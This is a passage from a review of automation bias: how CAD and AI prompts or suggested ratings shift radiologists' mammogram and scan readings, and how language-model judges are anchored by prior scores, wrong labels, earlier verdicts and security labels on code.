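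Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, returned to the trial's paper forms. Readers had drawn the position of each suspicious feature on a diagram and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers traced the software's prompts and an expert's outlines of the cancers onto transparencies, laid these over the forms, and recorded which features each reader had marked. They then analysed 82 cancerous features in the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. The software had correctly prompted 48 of these features.

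| Cancerous features | Change with CAD in how often readers marked them | Change with CAD in how often readers rated them suspicious (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly (48) | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Not prompted, or prompted as the wrong type (34) | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |

All four changes were significant on one-sided tests. They confirm that the software influenced readers, who did better on the features it prompted and worse on the others.

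Readers marked the unprompted features less often at any level of suspicion. This seems to favour early stopping, because readers might have kept marking the features with lower ratings if they had mostly seen and downgraded them. But the instructions asked readers to mark only what looked like cancer or needed further investigation. A reader who noticed a feature and dismissed it had no reason to mark it, so a blank on the form could mean that the reader never saw the feature or saw it and thought it harmless.

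The forms do show that prompts affected interpretation when they were present. Alberdi and colleagues report that readers rated many features as more suspicious with a prompt, even though they had also considered those features without one. Readers probably drew conclusions from the absence of a prompt too.

### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have long known of a related error called satisfaction of search, in which a reader finds one abnormality and then misses another in the same image. For example, a reader may report an obvious fracture and overlook a small tumour. A CAD prompt could have the same effect if readers feel finished with an image once they have dealt with the marked area.

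Satisfaction of search might explain some of the misses on cancers that the software marked only in the wrong place. It is a poor explanation for misses on the completely unmarked ones, because there the software marks nothing for the reader to find first. It would also predict a larger loss on wrongly marked cancers, but in the 2004 studies the loss was 13 points on those and 25 points on unmarked ones.

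In the 2008 analysis, about 13.5% of the recalls of patients with cancer occurred because the reader judged a harmless feature suspicious, without identifying the cancer. If false prompts were making readers stop searching too soon, such recalls should have been more common with CAD, but Alberdi and colleagues counted 196 with it and 196 without it. They caution that the count depends on how one decides whether a reader has identified the cancer.

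### What eye tracking adds

Eye trackers record where a reader looks, so they can test for early stopping more directly than forms can. Drew and colleagues used eye tracking in a 2012 experiment with an artificial CAD system. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, participants with CAD spent much more time on marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, much as in the British trial.

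A more recent experiment found a similar change in gaze but a better outcome. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms with and without a modern AI system. With it, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, spent a second longer on the cancers, and were more accurate overall. The researchers describe this as a more efficient search. Looking at less of the image could be efficient or careless, depending on how often the software leaves a cancer unmarked, and an average over all the cases is weak evidence about those cancers.

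In other tasks, radiologists take longer to read images with marks than without them. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD drew radiologists' eyes to polyps sooner in colon scans but made them spend more time on each scan. In Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues' *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected nodules and then, at least two weeks later, without them. With the boxes, they took about five seconds longer per image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs.

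Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for nodules with a correct box, so their result doesn't show how thoroughly radiologists search when the software has marked nothing. They did report accuracy on 12 nodules in images without any box. One radiologist found eight of these without the system and only two with it, while the other two improved from seven to eight and from five to seven with it. The average fell only because of the first radiologist.

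Eye tracking also confirms that radiologists often look at an abnormality and dismiss it. Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, tracked the eyes of 42 radiologists watching 30 videos of the inside of the colon, half of them with CAD, and found many such errors with small polyps. A missing mark could lead a radiologist to dismiss an abnormality they have seen. Both mechanisms probably operate, but it is unsettled how much each contributes.

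### Stronger and weaker readers

The British trial's average also combines readers of very different ability. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, scored each reader's unaided performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls patients regardless of whether they have cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, then used regression to estimate how the software's effect varied with ability and difficulty.

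For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Unaided, these six had found 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%, so the loss was larger than their advantage.

CAD did little good on the harder cancers partly because they were hard for the software to detect too. It correctly prompted 82% of the easier ones, which readers mostly found anyway, but only 27% of the harder ones.

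The confidence interval understates the uncertainty about the harm to strong readers. The researchers chose where to divide the readers and the cancers into groups after seeing where the effects appeared, and they call the analysis exploratory. The 14.5 points amount to about 13 verdicts by six people. Taylor and colleagues, analysing the same trial, had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

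Another concern is that some of the six probably scored highest in their unaided readings partly by luck, and would have done worse on any second reading. Povyakalo and colleagues think this regression to the mean had little influence, because readers' scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. But the relationship was close to significant (p = 0.08), so this is weak evidence that the effect was small.

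The 2008 analysis dealt with the problem better by scoring readers on both sets of readings together, and it still found that the most effective 10 to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on moderately difficult features. It used the same trial, however, so it is not independent confirmation. The harm also appeared on features that the software had prompted correctly, so missing marks can't fully explain it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts, many of them false, may distract readers who need little help.

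Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the trial showed no average effect because real gains and losses cancelled out. Their figures imply that the weaker readers gained about 32 correct verdicts on easier cancers, compared with the 13 that the strongest readers lost on harder ones. Both numbers are small relative to the nearly 3,000 decisions, partly because all 50 readers had recalled 18 of the 60 cancers unaided and so could not improve on those. The average would change with a different mix of readers or cancers.

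Taylor and colleagues' second experiment used a mix of cases that favoured the software. The researchers chose 44 cancers, all previously missed by a reader, and gave preference to those the software had prompted. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with the software, just short of statistical significance. On the set that Alberdi and colleagues filled with cancers the software had missed, readers using the same software recalled 52% of cancers, compared with 68% for readers without it.

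## How false prompts and wrong ratings change radiologists' decisions

Experienced radiologists dismiss most false prompts, and in some experiments they recalled fewer healthy patients with the software than without it. Inexperienced readers are easier to mislead. Even radiologists with many years of practice make large errors when the rating of a whole mammogram is wrong, although the best-known experiment can't show how many of those errors the ratings caused.

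### Prompts and recalls in a screening sample

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, studied how prompts relate to recalls. Eight readers at two British centres re-read about 10,000 screening mammograms from 1996. They first noted any abnormalities they saw, then looked at the prompts and decided whether they would recall the woman. The analysis covers 315 women who had cancer at the time or developed it later, and a random sample of 861 who did not. The software placed at least one prompt on 64% of all cases.

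| Cases | Recalled with such a prompt | Recalled without one |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women, prompt anywhere | 7% | 2% |
| Women with cancer, prompt anywhere | 58% | 7% |
| Women with cancer, prompt on the cancer itself | 82% | 15% |

Readers dismissed the prompts for 93% of the healthy women who had them, but still recalled healthy women with prompts more than four times as often as those without.

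The software drew larger prompts where it estimated a higher probability of cancer. Among healthy women with a prompt for a possible mass, readers recalled 10% of those with a large prompt and 5% of those with a small one. For cancers that the software had correctly marked as masses, readers recalled 94% with a large prompt and 71% with a small one. For cancers marked only as calcifications, which are specks of calcium, prompt size made no significant difference.

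An area that looks like cancer is likely to get both a large prompt and a recall even if the reader ignores the software, so none of this proves that the prompts changed anyone's decision. In the original 1996 screening, pairs of readers examined the same films without CAD. They detected 80 of the 119 cancers that the software later marked correctly (67%) but only five of the other 196 (3%). That gap is almost as wide as the one in the last row of the table, and prompts can't have caused it. (Many of the 196 cancers came to light years later and may have been invisible in 1996.) The study is therefore compatible with prompts influencing recalls a lot or hardly at all.

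### The same cases with and without prompts

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD, a comparison that Gilbert and colleagues lacked. Screening had passed all 120 as normal, but 31 of the women developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%, and found 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%. All 19 recalled more women with CAD. The software had marked 82% of the healthy cases, so false prompts are the most likely cause of the extra recalls of healthy women.

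In two other experiments, false prompts did not lead readers to recall more healthy patients. In the 2004 follow-up to the British trial, readers with CAD recalled slightly fewer of the falsely prompted healthy patients than readers without it, though the difference could be due to chance. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with a modern AI system. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had falsely marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women. The readers' median specificity on these cases rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the false prompts.

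AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. The AI placed three prompts on a normal mammogram and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read the mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it.

The low scores may have reassured them, since a score of 35 means the software rated the prompted area only mildly suspicious. Or the readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone, which would also help explain why their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. Everyone read unaided first, so the design can't separate the AI's influence from other changes between the two sessions, such as growing familiarity with the cases.

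Taib and colleagues advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts. But extra prompts take time. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The advice is also based on a study of experienced readers. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers acknowledge that these readers had little practice with AI and that the study tested only one vendor's software.

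Less experienced readers may not dismiss false prompts so easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans with false marks, the inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, but the drop among the inexperienced ones is large, and they usually recognised these scans as harmless without the AI.

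### Older CAD in everyday screening

In one comparison of 43 American mammography facilities, seven adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and their biopsies rose by about a fifth. Their cancer detection rate went from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the difference was not significant, since only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. False prompts are an obvious explanation for the extra recalls, though the comparison can't rule out other changes at the same facilities.

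A much larger study of later practice found no increase in wrongful recalls. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that American radiologists read using CAD between 2003 and 2009 with about 130,000 that they read without it. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD (85.3% against 87.3%), but the difference was well within the margin of error.

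Radiologists may have learned in the meantime to disregard most prompts, and they had good reason to. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, it would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts for every additional cancer found. But learning is only one possible explanation, because the two studies also differed in facilities, equipment and methods. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the later study's results.

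Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup result. Mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, and half of these radiologists used it for at least 93% of their readings. Still, a tool could keep causing misses after radiologists had learned to discount its alarms, if they continued to trust it when it flagged nothing.

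### Suggested ratings for the whole mammogram

A prompt marks a place for the reader to inspect. Some newer AI systems also rate the whole case, which gives the reader a conclusion to accept or reject. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such ratings with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. On this scale, 0 means the patient needs more imaging, 1 means negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer.

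Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
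| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to Inside Precision Medicine. When a wrong suggestion was higher than the true category, the inexperienced radiologists also moved towards it significantly more than either other group.

All three groups departed from correct suggestions about equally often, in 18 to 20% of cases. The most experienced radiologists were therefore better at telling which suggestions were wrong, not just more sceptical of all of them. They still gave an incorrect rating after more than half of the wrong suggestions.

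The experiment has no blind readings, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists doesn't measure deference. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20.

Some deference was also sensible. A radiologist who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have rated 28 correctly, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced group rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. On those figures, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, because they overruled many correct suggestions and caught few of the wrong ones. Blind readings would have shown whether they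 would have done better still with no suggestions.

The study also counted a wrong category as an error even when it didn't affect whether the patient would be recalled. For example, a radiologist who chose 2 instead of 1 was marked wrong, although neither category leads to recall. Some of the errors after wrong suggestions may have been of this kind, so the percentages aren't rates of missed cancers or unnecessary recalls.

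*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports an experiment that did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists assessed 200 mammograms unaided, with an AI's output, and with that output plus a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most affected the AI's output. When the researchers had deliberately made the output wrong, they recorded automation bias 36.1% of the time without the map and about 17% with it. The least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible.

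Maps may not always help in this way. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane warns that a saliency map shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The experiment had six readers, too few to show how often that happens.

Radiologists also defer to wrong opinions from colleagues, so "automation bias" is too narrow a name for the problem. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a radiologist gave the first opinion on a mammogram, and a second radiologist could accept, dismiss or add to it. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Perhaps the readers trusted the AI less, or perhaps its mistakes were easier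 to recognise.

### Warnings and the wording of marks

If over-reliance comes from misplaced trust, a warning might reduce it. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments, each with 40 people from the University of Warwick's participant pool who had no training in reading mammograms. The researchers inserted a few example masses into normal images, taught participants to recognise them, and marked some images with red boxes as if from CAD.

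In the first experiment, half of the participants read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half read that it was likely to make them miss a cancer if "incorrectly used". The two groups made about the same number of errors. Both missed the most masses when the box was in the wrong place, and boxes on images without a mass led to false alarms. Among the masses they found, participants also mistook cancers for benign masses more often when the box was somewhere else.

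The second experiment used a much stronger warning, telling one group that the boxes were often incorrect and adding "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When the box was wrong, this group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the other group. It found correctly marked cancers just as often. The third experiment repeated the test with cancers in 10% of the images instead of half. The warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses, which matters because cancers are far rarer than 10% in real screening.

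Over-reliance persisted in every experiment, and the effect of the warning is uncertain. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group was told to use the boxes, so part of the difference may come from that encouragement. A group with neutral instructions would have shown the effect of the warning alone. The statistical evidence for fewer misses in the second experiment was also weak.

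The boxes were also useful. In the second and third experiments, they appeared on 80% of images with a cancer and 25% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. When a tenth of the images contained a cancer, a box raised the chance of one from 10% to 26%. Participants who ignored the boxes as instructed would therefore have discarded real evidence. Participants apparently kept using the correct boxes, which may be why the warning did so little harm.

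Kunar and Watson suspected that a bright box on the image captures attention whether or not the viewer wants to use it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tried putting the software's opinion beside the image as text instead. They ran four experiments with 152 people from a Warwick research panel, who took part for course credit and were again not medical readers. Each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of them with an inserted cancer. The software's alarm read "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely", depending on the experiment. The other images carried no message in two experiments, and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two.

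Participants still over-relied on the software, so attention captured by a box can't be the whole cause. They raised more false alarms when the message pointed to a cancer and, overall, missed more cancers when it did not. The difference in misses was larger when every image had a message. In these experiments, the absence of a message was as strong evidence against cancer as the words "Cancer Absent", because the software failed to flag a third of the cancers in either case. But participants seem to have found the explicit assurance more persuasive.

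Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that design with radiologists. The case against the milder wording, "Cancer Likely", is less clear. When that message appeared on only some images, participants missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. This is the opposite of what over-reliance would produce, and the researchers could not explain it. They also had no group that worked without messages.

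These results may not apply well to professionals. Participants in Kunar and Watson's second experiment averaged less than two seconds per image, while the NHS readers in the study by Taib and colleagues took a median of 25 seconds or more per case. Students who have just learned what a cancer looks like are also less able to judge for themselves whether a mark is wrong. The aneurysm study and the BI-RADS experiment suggest that such people would be the easiest to mislead.

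### Why AI can help overall and still mislead

Despite these errors, radiologists who use modern AI often find more cancers. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading (reviewed in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

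The completed trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, because a higher detection rate would be less reassuring if more cancers surfaced later. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The number of screen readings fell by 44%, so many mammograms must have had one human reader instead of two. The trial therefore tested a whole way of organising screening, and its results don't isolate the effect of showing marks to a radiologist. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

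Smaller studies also found that radiologists performed better with AI. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, and were more accurate with AI. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (2025) found higher sensitivity and specificity with AI for all four of its radiologists, two of them trainees. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

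The same radiologist using the same software can produce the results of both papers, depending on how often the software is wrong, though Pesapane attributes the contrast between them to the human reader. Suppose that using the software raises the share of marked cancers a radiologist finds from 80% to 90%, but lowers the share of unmarked cancers they find from 40% to 20%. The table applies these invented rates to three sets of cancers.

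| Share of cancers the software misses | Cancers found unaided | Cancers found with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| 35%, as in the set used by Taib and colleagues | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| 67%, as in the 2004 follow-up | 53.3% | 43.3% |

With good software, a radiologist finds 7 more cancers in every 100 but misses half of the unmarked cancers they would have caught unaided. Researchers can measure this harm precisely by filling a test set with the software's errors, but their totals don't predict what happens in a clinic. Screening trials give realistic totals, which can hide a large loss for a small group of patients. Correct marks can likewise raise the average enough to hide a few errors caused by false prompts and wrong ratings.

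The relevant figure depends on why the second reviewer is there. A screening service that wants to find as many cancers as possible should prefer the software in the first row. A service that already acts on everything the software marks, and employs the radiologist to catch what it misses, should look only at the unmarked cancers, of which the radiologist now catches two in ten instead of four.

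The balance can also change after a clinic adopts a system. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser points out that an update to the AI or the mammography machine may alter the system's performance, and that even experienced radiologists who are used to good results might not notice. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its patients.

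## What AI reviewers do when shown an earlier score or verdict

Language models that review work also move towards earlier scores and verdicts, but by very different amounts. In one experiment, some models flagged over 25 percentage points more of the vulnerable code when an earlier label was changed from "safe" to "vulnerable". In another, models repeated a planted error in only 2.9% of rulings. These models could look up the disputed fact, which probably explains more of the difference than how capable they were.

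### A low score in the bookkeeping

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, using three versions of the prompt. The plain version contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another added a notice that the text was a revision. The full version added this notice, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4. They used only failing scores because, in the workflow they had in mind, only rejected drafts are reviewed again.

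The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations, and 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the full prompt with the plain one.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of evaluations that passed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
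| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score was below zero, though only just for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is wide, from a drop of 0.25 points to a drop of 1.14, because the change in its scores varied a lot from text to text.

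A modest drop in score matters when many drafts are close to the pass mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed many texts that it would have passed without the metadata. In a pipeline that sends failed drafts back for revision, one low score could therefore contribute to another.

Scores for code review fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other three kinds of text. Checking code against its purpose may be easier for judges than deciding how good a story is, but the experiment did not test this.

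Every prior score was low, so the results can't show whether a high one would have raised the judges' scores. The full prompt added an attempt number as well as the prior score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues attribute the fall to the whole block of metadata, not to the prior score alone.

### Whether the value of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues found some evidence that the value of a prior score makes little difference to the scores judges give. If judges treated the prior score as evidence, a 1.0 should lower their own scores more than a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 5 was 93% with the plain prompt. With a prior score, the probability that it began with a 4 was almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0,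 3.0 or 3.9.

This suggests that the presence of a low score mattered more than its value, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose this text because the effect on it was strong. GPT-4.1 also gave scores with decimals, so a higher prior score could have raised its score from 4.2 to 4.5 without changing the first digit. The researchers repeated the test on three Llama models, and the smallest showed a weaker version of the pattern. The other two hardly reacted to the metadata, so their results can't show which part of it matters.

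On a second text, a summary about relativity, the value of the prior score could instead explain nearly the whole effect. GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point of prior score. If the relationship was a straight line, its average score was about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after one of 3.9, which matches its average of 4.2 with the plain prompt.

### Wrong labels on real messages

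In the industry test described earlier, which used 441 marketing messages, a wrong label cut the share of an old classifier's errors that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. It also led GPT-4.1 to change 10.2% of its correct judgments to match the label. When GPT-4.1 received a revision notice without a label, it corrected 23.0% of the errors. The label is therefore the most likely cause of the harm, although the prompt that contained it also differed in other ways.

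Messages that were hard for both GPT-4.1 and the classifier accounted for more of their shared errors than the label did. GPT-4.1 made the same error as the classifier on 65.8% of the misclassified messages without seeing the classifier's label, and on 81.5% with the label. Hiding the label would therefore have lowered the rate of shared errors by about 16 percentage points, to about 66%.

GPT-4.1 also had some reason to defer to the classifier, since neither was clearly the better judge. The classifier had labelled 219 of the 441 messages correctly, and GPT-4.1 got about 215 right in blind review. But the researchers showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels. Correct labels might have helped it with the 52 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and GPT-4.1 had misjudged in blind review. The test measures the harm that wrong labels do, but it doesn't measure whether seeing all of the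 classifier's real labels would have made GPT-4.1 more or less accurate overall.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on the relativity summary and on the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

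| Instruction | Change in score with a low prior score | Change in accuracy with a wrong label | Correct judgments turned into the assigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | −7.8 points | 10.2% |
| Reason step by step | −0.63 | −5.5 points | 13.4% |
| Ignore the metadata | −0.46 | 0.0 points | 4.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning didn't make GPT-4.1 more independent of earlier scores and verdicts. On the summary, it raised the blind score from 4.25 to 4.46 but left the exposed score at about 3.8, so the gap widened. On the messages, the difference from the standard prompt could easily be due to chance. In blind review, reasoning raised the share of the classifier's errors that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 36.9%, but that share fell to 22.5% when GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label.

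The warning worked better on the messages, where it significantly reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong labels. Even with the warning, though, these labels lowered the share of the classifier's errors that reviewers corrected from 29.7% to 22.5%. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score barely depended on the prior score's value once the warning was added, but it still fell by about as much on average as it did without the warning.

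The numerical results come from one model and one summary, so neither instruction should be trusted to work in general. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant metadata where possible and testing any instruction on the model and task it is meant for.

### Reasons that change while the verdict stays

An earlier mark can also influence a judge's explanation. Tapwal and colleagues use "outcome anchoring" for a shift in verdicts towards an uninformative cue, and "rationale anchoring" for a shift in the stated reasons, which can happen even when the verdict stays the same. Rationale anchoring matters in layered review because people often read an explanation to check whether a verdict is sound.

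The clearest evidence comes from the test, mentioned earlier, in which one of two summaries was padded with redundant text that judges were expected to praise as "detail". When judges decided directly, 30 to 55% of their explanations used language that fitted the padding, but the padding raised that summary's share of the verdicts by only 4 to 11 percentage points. Many of these explanations therefore probably accompanied verdicts that the padding had not changed.

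The evidence on misleading labels is weaker. With the labels swapped and the verdict unchanged, 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were more like a description of the favoured label than a description of its opposite. The figure was 25 to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% or less for the other three models. These percentages are hard to interpret without a blind comparison, because even an explanation that ignored the labels would resemble one description more than the other.

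Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. But by their formula, 0.5 already means that two explanations have nothing in common, so these figures are implausibly high for explanations of the same verdict.

Their remedy is to make the judge record its evidence before it scores anything. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations but no verdict. It then scores both summaries using only these notes, which it can't change, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

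To test this, the researchers showed judges swapped labels, asked for a verdict and then revealed the correct labels. Judges changed their verdict 76 to 85% of the time when they had decided directly, and 76 to 82% of the time when they had considered the same four criteria without locking their notes. Judges with locked notes changed their verdict only 5 to 22% of the time.

Judges with locked notes also called 82 to 94% of blind comparisons a tie, which was usually right because the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases. Frequent ties can't fully explain why these judges' verdicts were stable, because judges who used the criteria without locked notes called 71 to 84% of blind comparisons a tie and still changed most of their verdicts after the reveal. Recording evidence first therefore looks promising, but the test covered only five small models. The judges could also see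 the labels while writing their notes, so the labels may have influenced the notes.

### A run of past verdicts

A model that reviews many items in one conversation can see its own earlier verdicts. These concern other items but may still affect its verdict on the current one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged 63 items, both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

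Temkit ran each combination ten times and compared the majority verdicts. Earlier answers changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of all comparisons and in 29% of those on code. Chance probably explains little of this, because the models were highly consistent when they judged the same item repeatedly on its own. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. The average shift was about twice as large on items where a model's blind verdicts varied most.

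The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit concludes that models tend to follow their past verdicts and also shift towards "no". But by the formula in the paper, the share of "yes" answers rose by 11 percentage points after mostly "no" answers, 10 after an even mix and 5 after mostly "yes" answers. The probability of a "yes", which Temkit recorded for two models, also rose after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" answers. If these figures are right, earlier answers made the models more lenient, especially when most of those answers were "no". Temkit's main remedy, a fresh session for each item, would avoid the problem either way.

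### Code labelled safe or vulnerable

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a verdict about the code they were reviewing. The code consisted of 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and a harmless counterpart of each. The prompt said that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" or, in a milder version, only that the code had passed or not passed its pre-merge checks. Each model saw every function with both labels, so the labels did not indicate which functions were vulnerable.

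The table shows how many more of the vulnerable functions each model flagged after an alarm than after an assurance, in percentage points.

| Model | Explicit label | Milder label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +27.7 | +9.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +7.8 |
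| GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | +21.6 |

Six models followed both the explicit label and the milder one. GPT-5.2 went against the explicit label, flagging about 9 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions after "VULNERABLE" than with no label. Mistral Small 3 also went against the explicit label but followed the milder one. The directions were the same on vulnerable Java and Python code.

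The labels didn't make the models any better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. The researchers also varied the code's supposed author and the wording of the task. Across all of these tests, each percentage point gained in the detection rate came with a rise of about one point in the false alarm rate. The models were poor at this task to begin with, since only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, roughly what they would have achieved by flagging functions at random.

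Shahriar and colleagues treat the extra false alarms as evidence of bias, because a closer look at harmless code should find nothing wrong. But an unbiased reviewer could also raise them. If it can barely tell vulnerable code from harmless code, it has little evidence beyond the label, so under Bayes' rule it should flag more of both after an alarm it has reason to trust.

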